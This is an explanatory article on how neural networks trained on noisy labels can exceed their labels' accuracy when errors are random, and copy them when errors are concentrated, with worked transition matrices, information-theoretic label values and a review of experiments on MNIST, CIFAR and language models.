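# Learning from noisy labels: how neural networks exceed the accuracy of their training labels, and which errors they copy

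## What does it mean for a network to be more accurate than its labels?

Learning from noisy labels is the part of machine learning that deals with training data in which some of the answers are wrong. Large datasets take their labels from paid crowd workers or from the text around a picture on a web page, and both are sometimes wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, cites real datasets in which 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels are wrong. Expert labels are also inconsistent. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Different doctors agreed on a grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again later gave it the same grade only 70.7% of the time.

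A neural network trained on noisy labels can copy their mistakes, or it can be right far more often than the labels are. The outcome depends largely on how the mistakes are distributed.

### From labels to a classifier

In supervised classification, a training set is a list of examples, each consisting of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a label, which is the class that some person or process assigned to that input. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels. The network computes a score for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

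Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how badly a network's probabilities fit a label during training. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of a photograph to which a network gives 21% for cat, 69% for chicken and 10% for dog. If the label is "chicken", the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If the label is "dog", it is about 2.30. Each training step shifts the weights to raise the label's probability and lower those of the other classes. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so if the picture shows a chicken but the label is "dog", the step moves the network towards "dog".

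Training pushes the network to match every label, including the wrong ones, but the same weights have to fit all the examples at once. Suppose that in a set of similar photographs, 60% are labeled "shirt" and 40% are labeled "T-shirt". The average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 for "shirt" and 0.4 for "T-shirt". The textbook's example is a blurry photograph that could be either garment, but the arithmetic is the same if every photograph is sharp, every garment is a shirt, and 40% of the labels are wrong. The best output is still 0.6 and 0.4, so the network's top answer is "shirt".

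### Exceeding the labels

The natural expectation is that label quality caps accuracy: a network that learns from a source that is wrong 40% of the time should itself be wrong at least 40% of the time. Guan and colleagues state this intuition in order to reject it. To say what its failure would amount to, write $Y$ for the true class of an input $X$, $\tilde Y$ for the label that the labelling process gives it, and $f(X)$ for the trained network's answer. The network is more accurate than its labels when

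$$P(f(X) \neq Y) < P(\tilde Y \neq Y).$$

The left side is the network's error rate on new inputs, and the right side is the error rate of the labels it learned from, both measured against the truth. The inequality does not imply that wrong labels are harmless. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) trained networks on data with far more wrong labels than right ones and found that clean labels always did better than noisy ones for the same amount of training data.

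Because the left side refers to true classes, experimenters have to test the network on clean labels, meaning labels they have good reason to trust. If the test labels came from the same faulty process as the training labels, and half of them were wrong, a network that classified every input correctly would score 50% and look no better than its labels.

This problem also affects widely used benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a 2021 paper, estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. Label errors at that rate start to matter a good deal when models' own error rates are no longer much higher. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had lexicographers review a standard test of whether a model can pick the right dictionary sense of a word,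 which led to 211 labels being changed and 56 items removed. They observe that a model that "misses" a mislabelled item is "penalized for being right". Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found worse problems in the physics benchmarks they audited in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. On the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts reviewed the questions and answers. Not all of that gain comes from correcting wrong answer keys, since the experts also dropped ill-posed questions (116 of 202 remained) and corrected faulty grading.

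### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the given and true labels, described as a random process. The standard description is a transition matrix $T$, a table with one row per true class and one column per label. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ receives label $j$, so every row sums to one. The tables here use three classes and invented numbers.

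**Random noise**, also called symmetric noise, falls on every wrong class with equal probability, whatever the example. With $K$ classes and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the diagonal entries are $1-\varepsilon$ and all the others are $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. For an error rate of 40%:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
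| truck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

**Class-dependent noise** has error probabilities that depend on the true class but not on the particular example. People confuse cats with dogs more than they confuse either with trucks, so a more lifelike table with the same 40% error rate might be:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
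| truck | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Real annotators confuse some classes more often than others. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The workers confused "truck" and "automobile" about 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than other pairs. In the extreme case, which Song and colleagues call pair noise, all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

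**Instance-dependent noise** has error probabilities that depend on the features of the example itself. No single table will do, and $T$ becomes a function $T(x)$ of the input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, show how such errors arise by degrading images step by step. As the contrast of one dog photograph drops, the fur, snout and ears fade until only a silhouette remains, and the silhouette looks like a black cat. Blots on a handwritten 4 close the gap at its top, and it turns into a plausible 9. For a very dim photograph, then, the table might be:

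| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

For a sharp, well-lit photograph, the diagonal entries might all be 0.98. Averaging the tables for dim and sharp photographs gives one table for the whole dataset, which may show that most dogs are labelled "dog". This average hides the fact that the errors are concentrated in dim photographs of dogs, which are usually labelled "cat". An error that recurs predictably on a recognisable kind of input is a systematic error, and a network can learn it just as it learns anything else about the pictures.

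### The noisy posterior and its mode

Take one input and imagine sending it through the labelling process again and again. The probabilities of the labels it would receive are its noisy posterior. It follows from the transition matrix and from the clean posterior, which is the probability of each true class given the input. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write the relation as $\tilde\eta(x) = T(x)^\top \eta(x)$, where $\eta$ is the clean posterior and $\tilde\eta$ the noisy one. (They call the matrix $E$.) Written out for a single label $j$:

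$$P(\tilde Y = j \mid x) = \sum_i T_{ij}(x)\, P(Y = i \mid x).$$

When the true class is certain, the sum has only one nonzero term, and the noisy posterior is a row of the matrix. Under the random noise above, a clear photograph of a dog has a noisy posterior of 0.2 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.2 for truck. If the photograph is ambiguous, with a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a cat, the noisy posterior is 0.32 for cat, 0.48 for dog and 0.20 for truck.

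Cross-entropy training moves a network's outputs toward the noisy posterior, as the shirt and T-shirt argument shows. A network with enough data and no errors of its own would output exactly these probabilities. Whether it is then more accurate than its labels depends on how we choose an answer from them.

One way is to sample, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities. For the plain dog photograph, the network then answers "dog" 60% of the time and errs 40% of the time, as often as the labels did. The other way is to return the mode, the most probable answer. For this photograph the mode is "dog", so the same network is right every time. For the dim dog photograph the mode is "cat", so the network is wrong every time.

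A language model's temperature setting moves between these two procedures. At temperature 1 the model samples from its learned distribution, and near 0 it returns the most likely answer. In between, a temperature of $t$ raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes the most likely answer even more likely.

A real network's outputs need not match the noisy posterior, so the class it rates most probable may not be the posterior's mode. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and objects after changing the label of 30% of the cats to "object". For any cat, the mode of the noisy posterior was still "animal", at 70%. But they trained the network to interpolation, where it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. It then classified roughly 30% of new cats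 as objects, so its top choices behaved like samples from the noisy posterior.

### Half wrong, and four-fifths wrong

With ten classes, the true class can remain the most likely label even when most labels are wrong. Suppose that half of all labels are wrong and that the errors are random. For an input whose class is clear, the true class keeps 50% of the noisy posterior, and the other 50% is divided among nine wrong classes, at about 5.6% each. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the true class keeps 20% and each wrong class gets about 8.9%. The lead disappears only at an error rate of 90%, where all ten classes are at 10% and the labels carry no information.

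The true class is the most common label both when half the labels are wrong and when 80% are. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives the right answer 90% of the time in the first case but only 36% of the time in the second, because the true class has a smaller lead over the other classes.

Training on noisy labels favours a network that ranks the true class first but gives it only moderate probability. In the case where half the labels are wrong, a network that outputs the noisy posterior has an average loss of about 1.79. A network that puts 99% on the true class and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes has an average loss of about 3.41, because its loss on every wrong label is very high.

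Guan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits after changing each label to one of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.5 or 0.8. The error rates on true labels were 2.29% and 8.23%, respectively. Each image's label was fixed before training, so seeing the same image repeatedly could not reveal the probabilities of its noisy labels. The network had to pool the labels of similar images.

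Other experimenters describe noise in different units. Rolnick and colleagues keep every clean label and add $a$ random labels for each one, drawn evenly from all $m$ classes, the true one included. Out of every $1+a$ labels, one is certainly correct, and on average $a/m$ of the random ones are correct by luck. The correct share is therefore

$$\frac{1 + a/m}{1 + a}.$$

Each wrong class receives $(a/m)/(1+a)$, so the true class leads each of them by exactly $1/(1+a)$. To go the other way, a wrong share of $w$ corresponds to $a = w/(1 - 1/m - w)$. For ten classes:

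| Random labels per clean label | Correct share | Share of each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% |

The last row is the most extreme case that Rolnick and colleagues tried, with 11 correct labels in every 101. Two datasets with the same share of correct labels can contain different amounts of information. Corrupting 80% of 50,000 labels leaves about 10,000 correct ones. Adding eight random labels to each of 50,000 clean ones also makes 20% of the labels correct, but gives about 90,000 correct labels.

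All of this assumed that the errors spread evenly. Keep the ten classes and the 80% error rate, and let every error for a given class fall on the same wrong class, as if four out of five people who saw a 4 wrote down "9". The true class still has 20% of the noisy posterior, but its one rival has 80%. For a network that has learned the noisy posterior exactly, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Errors spread over nine classes | Errors all on one class |
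|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Network's error rate when it samples | 80% | 80% |
| Network's error rate when it returns the mode | 0% | 100% |
| Score of the mode against equally noisy test labels | 20% | 80% |

Returning the mode removed every error in the first case, but it makes the network worse than its labels in the second. A noisy test set would also rank the two networks in the wrong order. The test remains misleading if the networks sample from the label distribution instead. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) derives a formula for how often a network that reproduces the label distribution agrees with equally noisy test labels. By this formula, they agree about 11% of the time when the errors are spread out and 68% of the time when they fall on one class. Human labels sometimes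 have a wrong mode. When Wei and colleagues had crowd workers label CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the most common label was wrong for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars.

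## How accurate can a network become when most of its labels are random?

As long as the true class remains the most common label, a network that learned the noisy posterior exactly would make no errors. Real networks have limited data and imperfect training, so only experiments can show how close they come. Two studies from 2017 tested this by adding noise in different ways. Guan and colleagues replaced correct labels with wrong ones, while Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct labels and added random ones.

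### Replacing correct labels with wrong ones

Guan and colleagues trained a very simple network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, followed by a layer of 32 units and ten outputs. They used 50,000 images for training and another 10,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of the test digits, compared with 2.29% when half the labels were wrong and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Making about 40,000 of the 50,000 training labels wrong therefore raised the error rate by roughly seven percentage points. The error rate climbed steeply when even more labels were wrong.

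In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) applied the same kind of noise to the same digits, with ten training runs at each noise level. Their network had two layers of 512 units and no convolution. Its best accuracy was 98.6% with clean labels, 96.5% with 40% of the labels wrong, 94.8% with 60% wrong and 86.3% with 80% wrong. Accuracy followed the same pattern that Guan and colleagues found, but fell further at the highest noise level.

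Accuracy in the replication also depended heavily on when training stopped. In the noisy runs, it peaked within about six passes through the data. After 200 passes, the network had fitted nearly all of the wrong labels, and its accuracy at the same three noise levels had fallen to 65.9%, 43.0% and 20.0%. Baygorrea and Gomes identified the peak by testing on clean labels, which someone with only noisy data could not do.

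### What a noisy label is worth

Guan and colleagues also asked how many noisy labels it takes to replace one clean label. Their answer uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If ten classes are equally common, a clean label removes all the uncertainty about the class and so carries $\ln 10$, or about 2.303 nats. For random noise with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, a label carries

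$$I = \ln K + (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty before anyone sees the label. The other two terms are negative, and they subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. When 80% of the labels are wrong,

$$I = 2.3026 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{9} = 2.3026 - 0.3219 - 1.9363 = 0.0444.$$

Dividing by 2.3026 gives about 0.019, so one of these labels is worth about a fiftieth of a clean one. Guan and colleagues calculated that 60,000 of them should be equivalent to 1,148 clean labels. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. The match is good, but this is a single check on an easy dataset.

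The same formula gives the value of 60,000 labels at other error rates:

| Labels wrong | Nats per label | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.303 | 60,000 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 13,300 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 1,160 |
| 85% | 0.012 | 320 |
| 88% | 0.002 | 55 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.105 | 2,750 |

The table shows why errors climb steeply past 80%. At 88%, the true class is still the most common label, but the whole training set is equivalent to only five or six clean examples of each digit.

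A label that is always wrong rules out one class, so it carries more information than a label that is wrong 80% of the time. But a network doesn't automatically turn that information into right answers. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label with a random wrong one, their network ended with a test accuracy of 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. In a sense, the network had learned which digit each image was, but it ranked that digit low.

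The information in a label also fails to predict accuracy when the errors follow a pattern. If 80% of the labels for each digit were changed to the next digit up, each label would carry 1.80 nats and would count as 78% of a clean label under the rule, even though the most common label for every digit would be wrong. The rule predicts accuracy only when the noise is random and the true class is still the most common label, and Guan and colleagues offered it only for random noise.

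With two classes, a label becomes worthless at an error rate of 50%, and most of its value has gone well before that. By the same formula, it is worth 28% of a clean label when 20% of labels are wrong, and 3% when 40% are. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives results in this range. The experiments trained three language models to sort reviews into positive and negative, with some of the labels flipped:

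| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the drops at 40% are much larger.

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) extends the rule to any table of error probabilities by dividing the mutual information by the entropy (total uncertainty) of the true classes. For two classes with an error rate $\eta$ close to one half, the result shrinks in proportion to $(1-2\eta)^2$. In older learning theory, this factor is the number of clean examples that one noisy example replaces. At 40% noise it equals 0.04, or 4%, close to the 3% above.

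Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use the factor to motivate a formula for how a language model's loss depends on model size, data volume and data quality. They approximate the factor by the square of the share of correct labels, which is rather generous. At 10% noise, the square is 0.81, while the original factor is 0.64. When they added noise to translation and language-modelling data, the effective amount of data fell less than proportionally with quality, a milder penalty than the theory gives for flipped labels.

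### Adding random labels to correct ones

Rolnick and colleagues trained networks with up to 100 random labels for each clean one on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10, and 5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | over 70% (top-5) |

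The ImageNet figure is easier to reach than the others because it is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. At 100 random labels per clean one, a convolutional network with four layers reached 91% on MNIST, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40%. As the number of random labels grew, networks with hidden layers but no convolution lost accuracy more slowly than the perceptron and faster than the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with four and six layers lost accuracy sooner than a residual network with 101 layers, which did best even though larger networks have more room to store wrong labels.

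*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh et al., 2025) suggests that moderate label noise harms large networks mostly in the final layer, where the network converts its features into class scores. The study compared the hidden features of networks trained with and without noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In large networks, moderate noise left these features almost as informative as clean labels did.

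In the main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images for the random labels. At the highest ratio, an MNIST digit appeared about a hundred times with different labels, so a network could in principle have taken a vote over its labels. Guan and colleagues had prevented this by giving each image a single label. To test whether reusing images mattered, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 clean MNIST digits and attached the random labels either to those same digits or to new ones. The results were essentially identical.

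Mislabelled pictures did less harm when they came from outside the dataset. Adding CIFAR-100 pictures, which belong to different classes, with random CIFAR-10 labels lowered accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself. Random labels on images of pure static had no appreciable effect. Web searches for training pictures return many irrelevant ones, so the main experiments may overstate the harm from noise in datasets collected this way.

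### A hundred random labels are not a hundred wrong labels

"100 random labels per clean label" is easily misread as "100 wrong labels per correct label", which would have a very different result. With ten classes, 100 wrong labels split evenly among the nine wrong classes would give each about eleven labels. The true class would have only one, making it the rarest. For the true class to be the most common, there must be fewer than nine wrong labels per correct one.

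The experiments stayed within that limit because some of the random labels were correct. The most extreme MNIST condition, with 11 correct labels in every 101, had about eight wrong labels per correct one. The CIFAR-10 condition had 4.5, and the ImageNet condition had about five, since a random label is almost never correct when there are a thousand classes.

A similar miscount occurred in recent work on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out solutions to problems and earns a reward when its final answer matches a stored one. An earlier study had reported that training on only incorrect stored answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers were correct.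 Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking software had missed other correct answers written in a different form. After they removed the correct answers, training on the rest gave accuracy on math tests 8 to 10 points lower than training on clean data. It did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in the required format.

This kind of training suffers less when only some of the answers are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of the answers randomly altered. With 90% altered, about 120 correct answers remained, and the model did worse than one trained on a single correct example. The kind of error also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced each correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and a Llama model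 learned these wrong answers nearly as fast as the correct ones.

### How much clean data the noise demands

Rolnick and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set. Their convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST with 10 random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with 50. Training failed when the clean set was smaller than a threshold that rose with the noise, and more data helped little once the set was well above that threshold. An 18-layer network on ImageNet behaved similarly. Across noise levels, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than the ratio of random to clean labels.

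The mutual-information rule predicts nearly this. With $a$ random labels per clean one, the true class is more probable than each wrong class by $1/(1+a)$. Each label's information is roughly proportional to the square of that difference when the difference is small. For a fixed clean set, the number of labels grows only as $1+a$, so the total information falls roughly as $1/(1+a)$, and the clean set has to grow in proportion to $1+a$ to keep it constant. If the rule were perfect, the datasets in the two measured cases would be equivalent to the same number of clean labels. By the exact formula, the 22,000 labels at the lower ratio are equivalent to about 290 clean labels, and the 510,000 at the higher ratio to about 365.

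Heavy label noise is tolerable only for someone who can collect far more data. Guan and colleagues, for example, found that about 1,000 clean labels worked as well as 60,000 noisy ones.

### Batch size and learning rate

Each training step averages the weight changes computed from a batch of examples. At the highest ratio of random to clean labels used on MNIST, a batch of 128 has only about 1.3 clean labels on average. The rest are random, and their effects roughly cancel, which leaves a slight change towards the true classes. In a small batch, leftover noise from the random labels can easily outweigh that change.

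Rolnick and colleagues tested this account by training a small convolutional network with batches of 32 to 256 examples, and the larger batches held up better as noise increased. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect. With $m$ classes and $\hat y_k$ for the network's probability of class $k$, the loss for one image is then proportional to

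$$-\ln \hat y_{\text{true}} - \frac{a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ln \hat y_k.$$

The first term rewards confidence in the true class. The second is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, and its weight grows with $a$. Together they favour a flatter set of probabilities with the true class still on top. Trained this way, the network lost no accuracy as the simulated noise rose, so diluting the signal does no harm when the average is exact. But the averaged loss identifies the true class of every image, so this result doesn't establish that bigger batches could overcome the noise in a dataset with one unreliable label per image.

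Label noise also lowered the best learning rate. For a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, the rate that worked best with clean labels made training unstable with noisy ones. In their main experiments, Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, so their main accuracy figures reflect some tuning.

### When one wrong label is more common than the others

Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly over the wrong classes, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise on MNIST, with 20 random labels for every clean one. At this ratio, uniform noise gives the true class 3 of every 21 labels (14.3%) and each wrong class 2 (9.5%). A parameter $\delta$ controls how unevenly the wrong labels are distributed. At $\delta = 0$ they are uniform, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong label is as frequent as the correct one. The frequencies of the other wrong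 labels decline linearly from the most common to the least common.

Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1. The correct label only had to be slightly more common than the most common wrong label. Which wrong label was most common also made little difference. Rolnick and colleagues tried favouring the digits that networks most often confuse with the true one, the digits they least often confuse with it, and digits in random order. The random order lowered accuracy slightly more than favouring the most easily confused digits did.

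Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, got a less encouraging result with text. They trained a model that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. With clean labels, its accuracy was 86.9%. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, while errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and errors in 40% by 8.7 points. When they instead changed 20% of the labels to the option the model already confused most easily with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, even though correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones four to one.

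The two findings can both be true. Rolnick and colleagues kept the noise equally skewed and varied which wrong labels it favored, while Khan and Misri compared skewed noise with uniform noise. Khan and Misri had only 2,818 training examples, so their model had few similar cases to average over, and they ran each noisy condition once. They didn't test a fixed but unrelated wrong option, so their experiment can't separate the effect of concentrating the errors from the effect of making them plausible.

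### Errors that depend on the image

In both 2017 studies, the chance that a label was wrong depended at most on the image's true class, not on the individual image. A scrawled 4 was no more likely to be mislabeled as a 9 than a neat 4. People and models make most of their mistakes on particular kinds of input, so a network trained on their labels may not reach the same accuracy.

Xu and colleagues compared random label errors with a model's labeling errors on medical images. They had BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text, label tissue samples as cancerous or healthy, and 27.2% of its labels were wrong. They then trained one set of networks on 50,000 of these labels and another on correct labels flipped at random at the same rate. The networks trained on random flips had an AUC, the probability of rating a randomly chosen cancerous sample above a randomly chosen healthy one, of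 0.94 to 0.96. Those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.85.

On chest X-rays the order reversed. Networks trained on randomly flipped labels scored 0.58 to 0.60, while those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored about 0.62. Each X-ray had fifteen yes-or-no labels, most of them for rare conditions, so flipping 28% of the labels at random created far more false positives than there were true cases. BiomedCLIP's rough judgement of whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal still provided some information about most of the diseases.

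## Why do random errors cancel, and what must be true of the labels?

With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, the true class was still the most common label when the errors were random, but not when they all fell on one wrong class. Random errors do this little harm with any number of classes, because they add the same amount to every class's share of the labels and shrink the differences between classes by the same factor.

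### What training converges to

Take one input, and write $p_j$ for the noisy posterior probability of label $j$ and $q_j$ for the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Averaged over the labels that the input could receive, the cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_j p_j \ln q_j$. To find the best outputs, subtract the loss of a network that outputs the noisy posterior itself. Because $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$,

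$$-\sum_j p_j \ln q_j + \sum_j p_j \ln p_j = -\sum_j p_j \ln \frac{q_j}{p_j} \;\ge\; -\sum_j (q_j - p_j) = 0.$$

The last sum is zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. No output $q$ has a lower loss than the noisy posterior $p$, and the two losses are equal only when $q = p$. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) note in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that the same is true of squared error.

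This result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to output the noisy posterior at every input. With limited data, a large network can memorize individual wrong labels. A model that is too simple can't fit every input, so it fits some at the expense of others, and noise can change which ones. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mild random noise reduced linear models to nearly random guessing.

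### The error rate at which the lead disappears

Random noise with error rate $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes simplifies the formula for the noisy posterior, because an input can receive label $j$ in only two ways. Either its true class is $j$ and the label is right, or its true class is something else and the error happens to land on $j$. Adding the two gives

$$\tilde\eta_j = (1-\varepsilon)\,\eta_j + \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}(1-\eta_j) = \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + c\,\eta_j, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{K\varepsilon}{K-1}.$$

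Random errors multiply every clean probability by the same factor $c$, which shrinks it, and then add the same constant for every class. As long as $c$ is positive, the classes stay in the same order, so the most likely class doesn't change. For the ambiguous photograph that was 70% likely to be a dog and 30% likely to be a cat, an error rate of 40% makes $c$ equal to 0.4, so the 40-point lead of "dog" over "cat" shrinks to 16 points.

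The factor $c$ is positive when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. Zhu and colleagues tested this limit in two simulations by flipping labels evenly. Accuracy collapsed at an error rate of about 50% on two classes of synthetic points and 90% on MNIST digits.

They also worked out how far the noise can depart from this pattern. If each input belongs to one class with certainty, the noise preserves the mode whenever each row of the transition matrix has its largest entry on the diagonal. The errors may then favor some wrong classes over others and may depend on the input. If some inputs are ambiguous, noise preserves the mode for every possible clean posterior only if it spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes at each input, although the error rate may vary from one input to another.

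The class-dependent table for cats, dogs and trucks shows how ambiguity causes trouble. Each class's own label is the most common one in its row, at 60%. Now take a blurry photograph that is 52% likely to show a truck and 48% likely to show a dog. Its noisy posterior is

$$P(\text{"truck"}) = 0.52 \times 0.6 + 0.48 \times 0.05 = 0.336,$$
$$P(\text{"dog"}) = 0.52 \times 0.2 + 0.48 \times 0.6 = 0.392.$$

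The remaining 0.272 goes to "cat". The best answer is "truck", but the most common label is "dog", because trucks are mislabeled "dog" four times as often as dogs are mislabeled "truck".

Label noise changes the network's predicted probabilities even when its top choice stays the same. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, a 2025 paper, defines a loss as noise-tolerant if whatever minimizes it on noisy data also minimizes it on clean data. Cross-entropy does not meet this definition even when the noise is random, because the probabilities that minimize it on noisy data are those of the noisy labels given the input, rather than those of the clean labels.

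### The same argument for a single training step

In a training step, cross-entropy pushes the score of class $k$ in proportion to $y_k - q_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others. Suppose there are $a$ random labels for each clean one and $m$ classes, as in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues. Write $t_k$ for the correct label, 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The average push is then

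$$\frac{1}{1+a}\,(t_k - q_k) \;+\; \frac{a}{1+a}\left(\frac{1}{m} - q_k\right).$$

The first term is the push that clean labels would give, divided by $1+a$. The second comes from the random labels and pulls every probability toward $1/m$. An untrained network already gives each class a probability of about $1/m$, so the second term is close to zero at the start. With 100 random labels per clean one, the push is initially in the same direction as with clean labels, but 1/101 as strong.

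Rolnick and colleagues use this account to explain why their simulated infinite batches lost no accuracy, because more noise shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. Later in training, this is only approximately true. As the network becomes confident, the pull toward $1/m$ grows, and it cancels the first term once the true class's probability equals that class's share of the labels. If the wrong classes all have equal probabilities, the direction stays the same until that point.

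Errors concentrated on one wrong class change the direction of the average gradient. Suppose four out of five pictures of a 4 are labeled "9", and an untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The average push is then $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ on the score for 4 and $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$ on the score for 9. A larger batch estimates that average more precisely, but the push on 9 is still larger.

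### Random noise in learning theory

The two-class version of the argument is older than deep learning. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that chooses among a finite number of yes-or-no rules. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from travelers' appearance and behavior. Some labels are wrong because an inspector overlooks a smuggler's stash, or detains an innocent traveler after someone else hid contraband in the luggage. Each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and $\varepsilon$ must be below one half.

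With clean data, the official could discard every rule that ever disagrees with an example. With noisy data, even the correct rule will disagree with some, so Angluin and Laird choose the rule that disagrees least. Suppose a rule's true error rate is $d$. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong:

$$d(1-\varepsilon) + (1-d)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,d.$$

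The expected rate of disagreement rises with $d$, so the rule with the lowest rate is also the most accurate. If one of the rules is perfect, its rate is $\varepsilon$, so the learner can estimate the noise without any clean labels. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is the value of $c$ for two classes.

Noise shrinks the differences between rules, so the learner needs more examples to tell them apart. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the number of examples that is enough to reach an error rate below $\tau$ with probability $1-\delta$ when there are $N$ rules and one of them is perfect:

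$$m \ge \frac{2}{\tau^2 (1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

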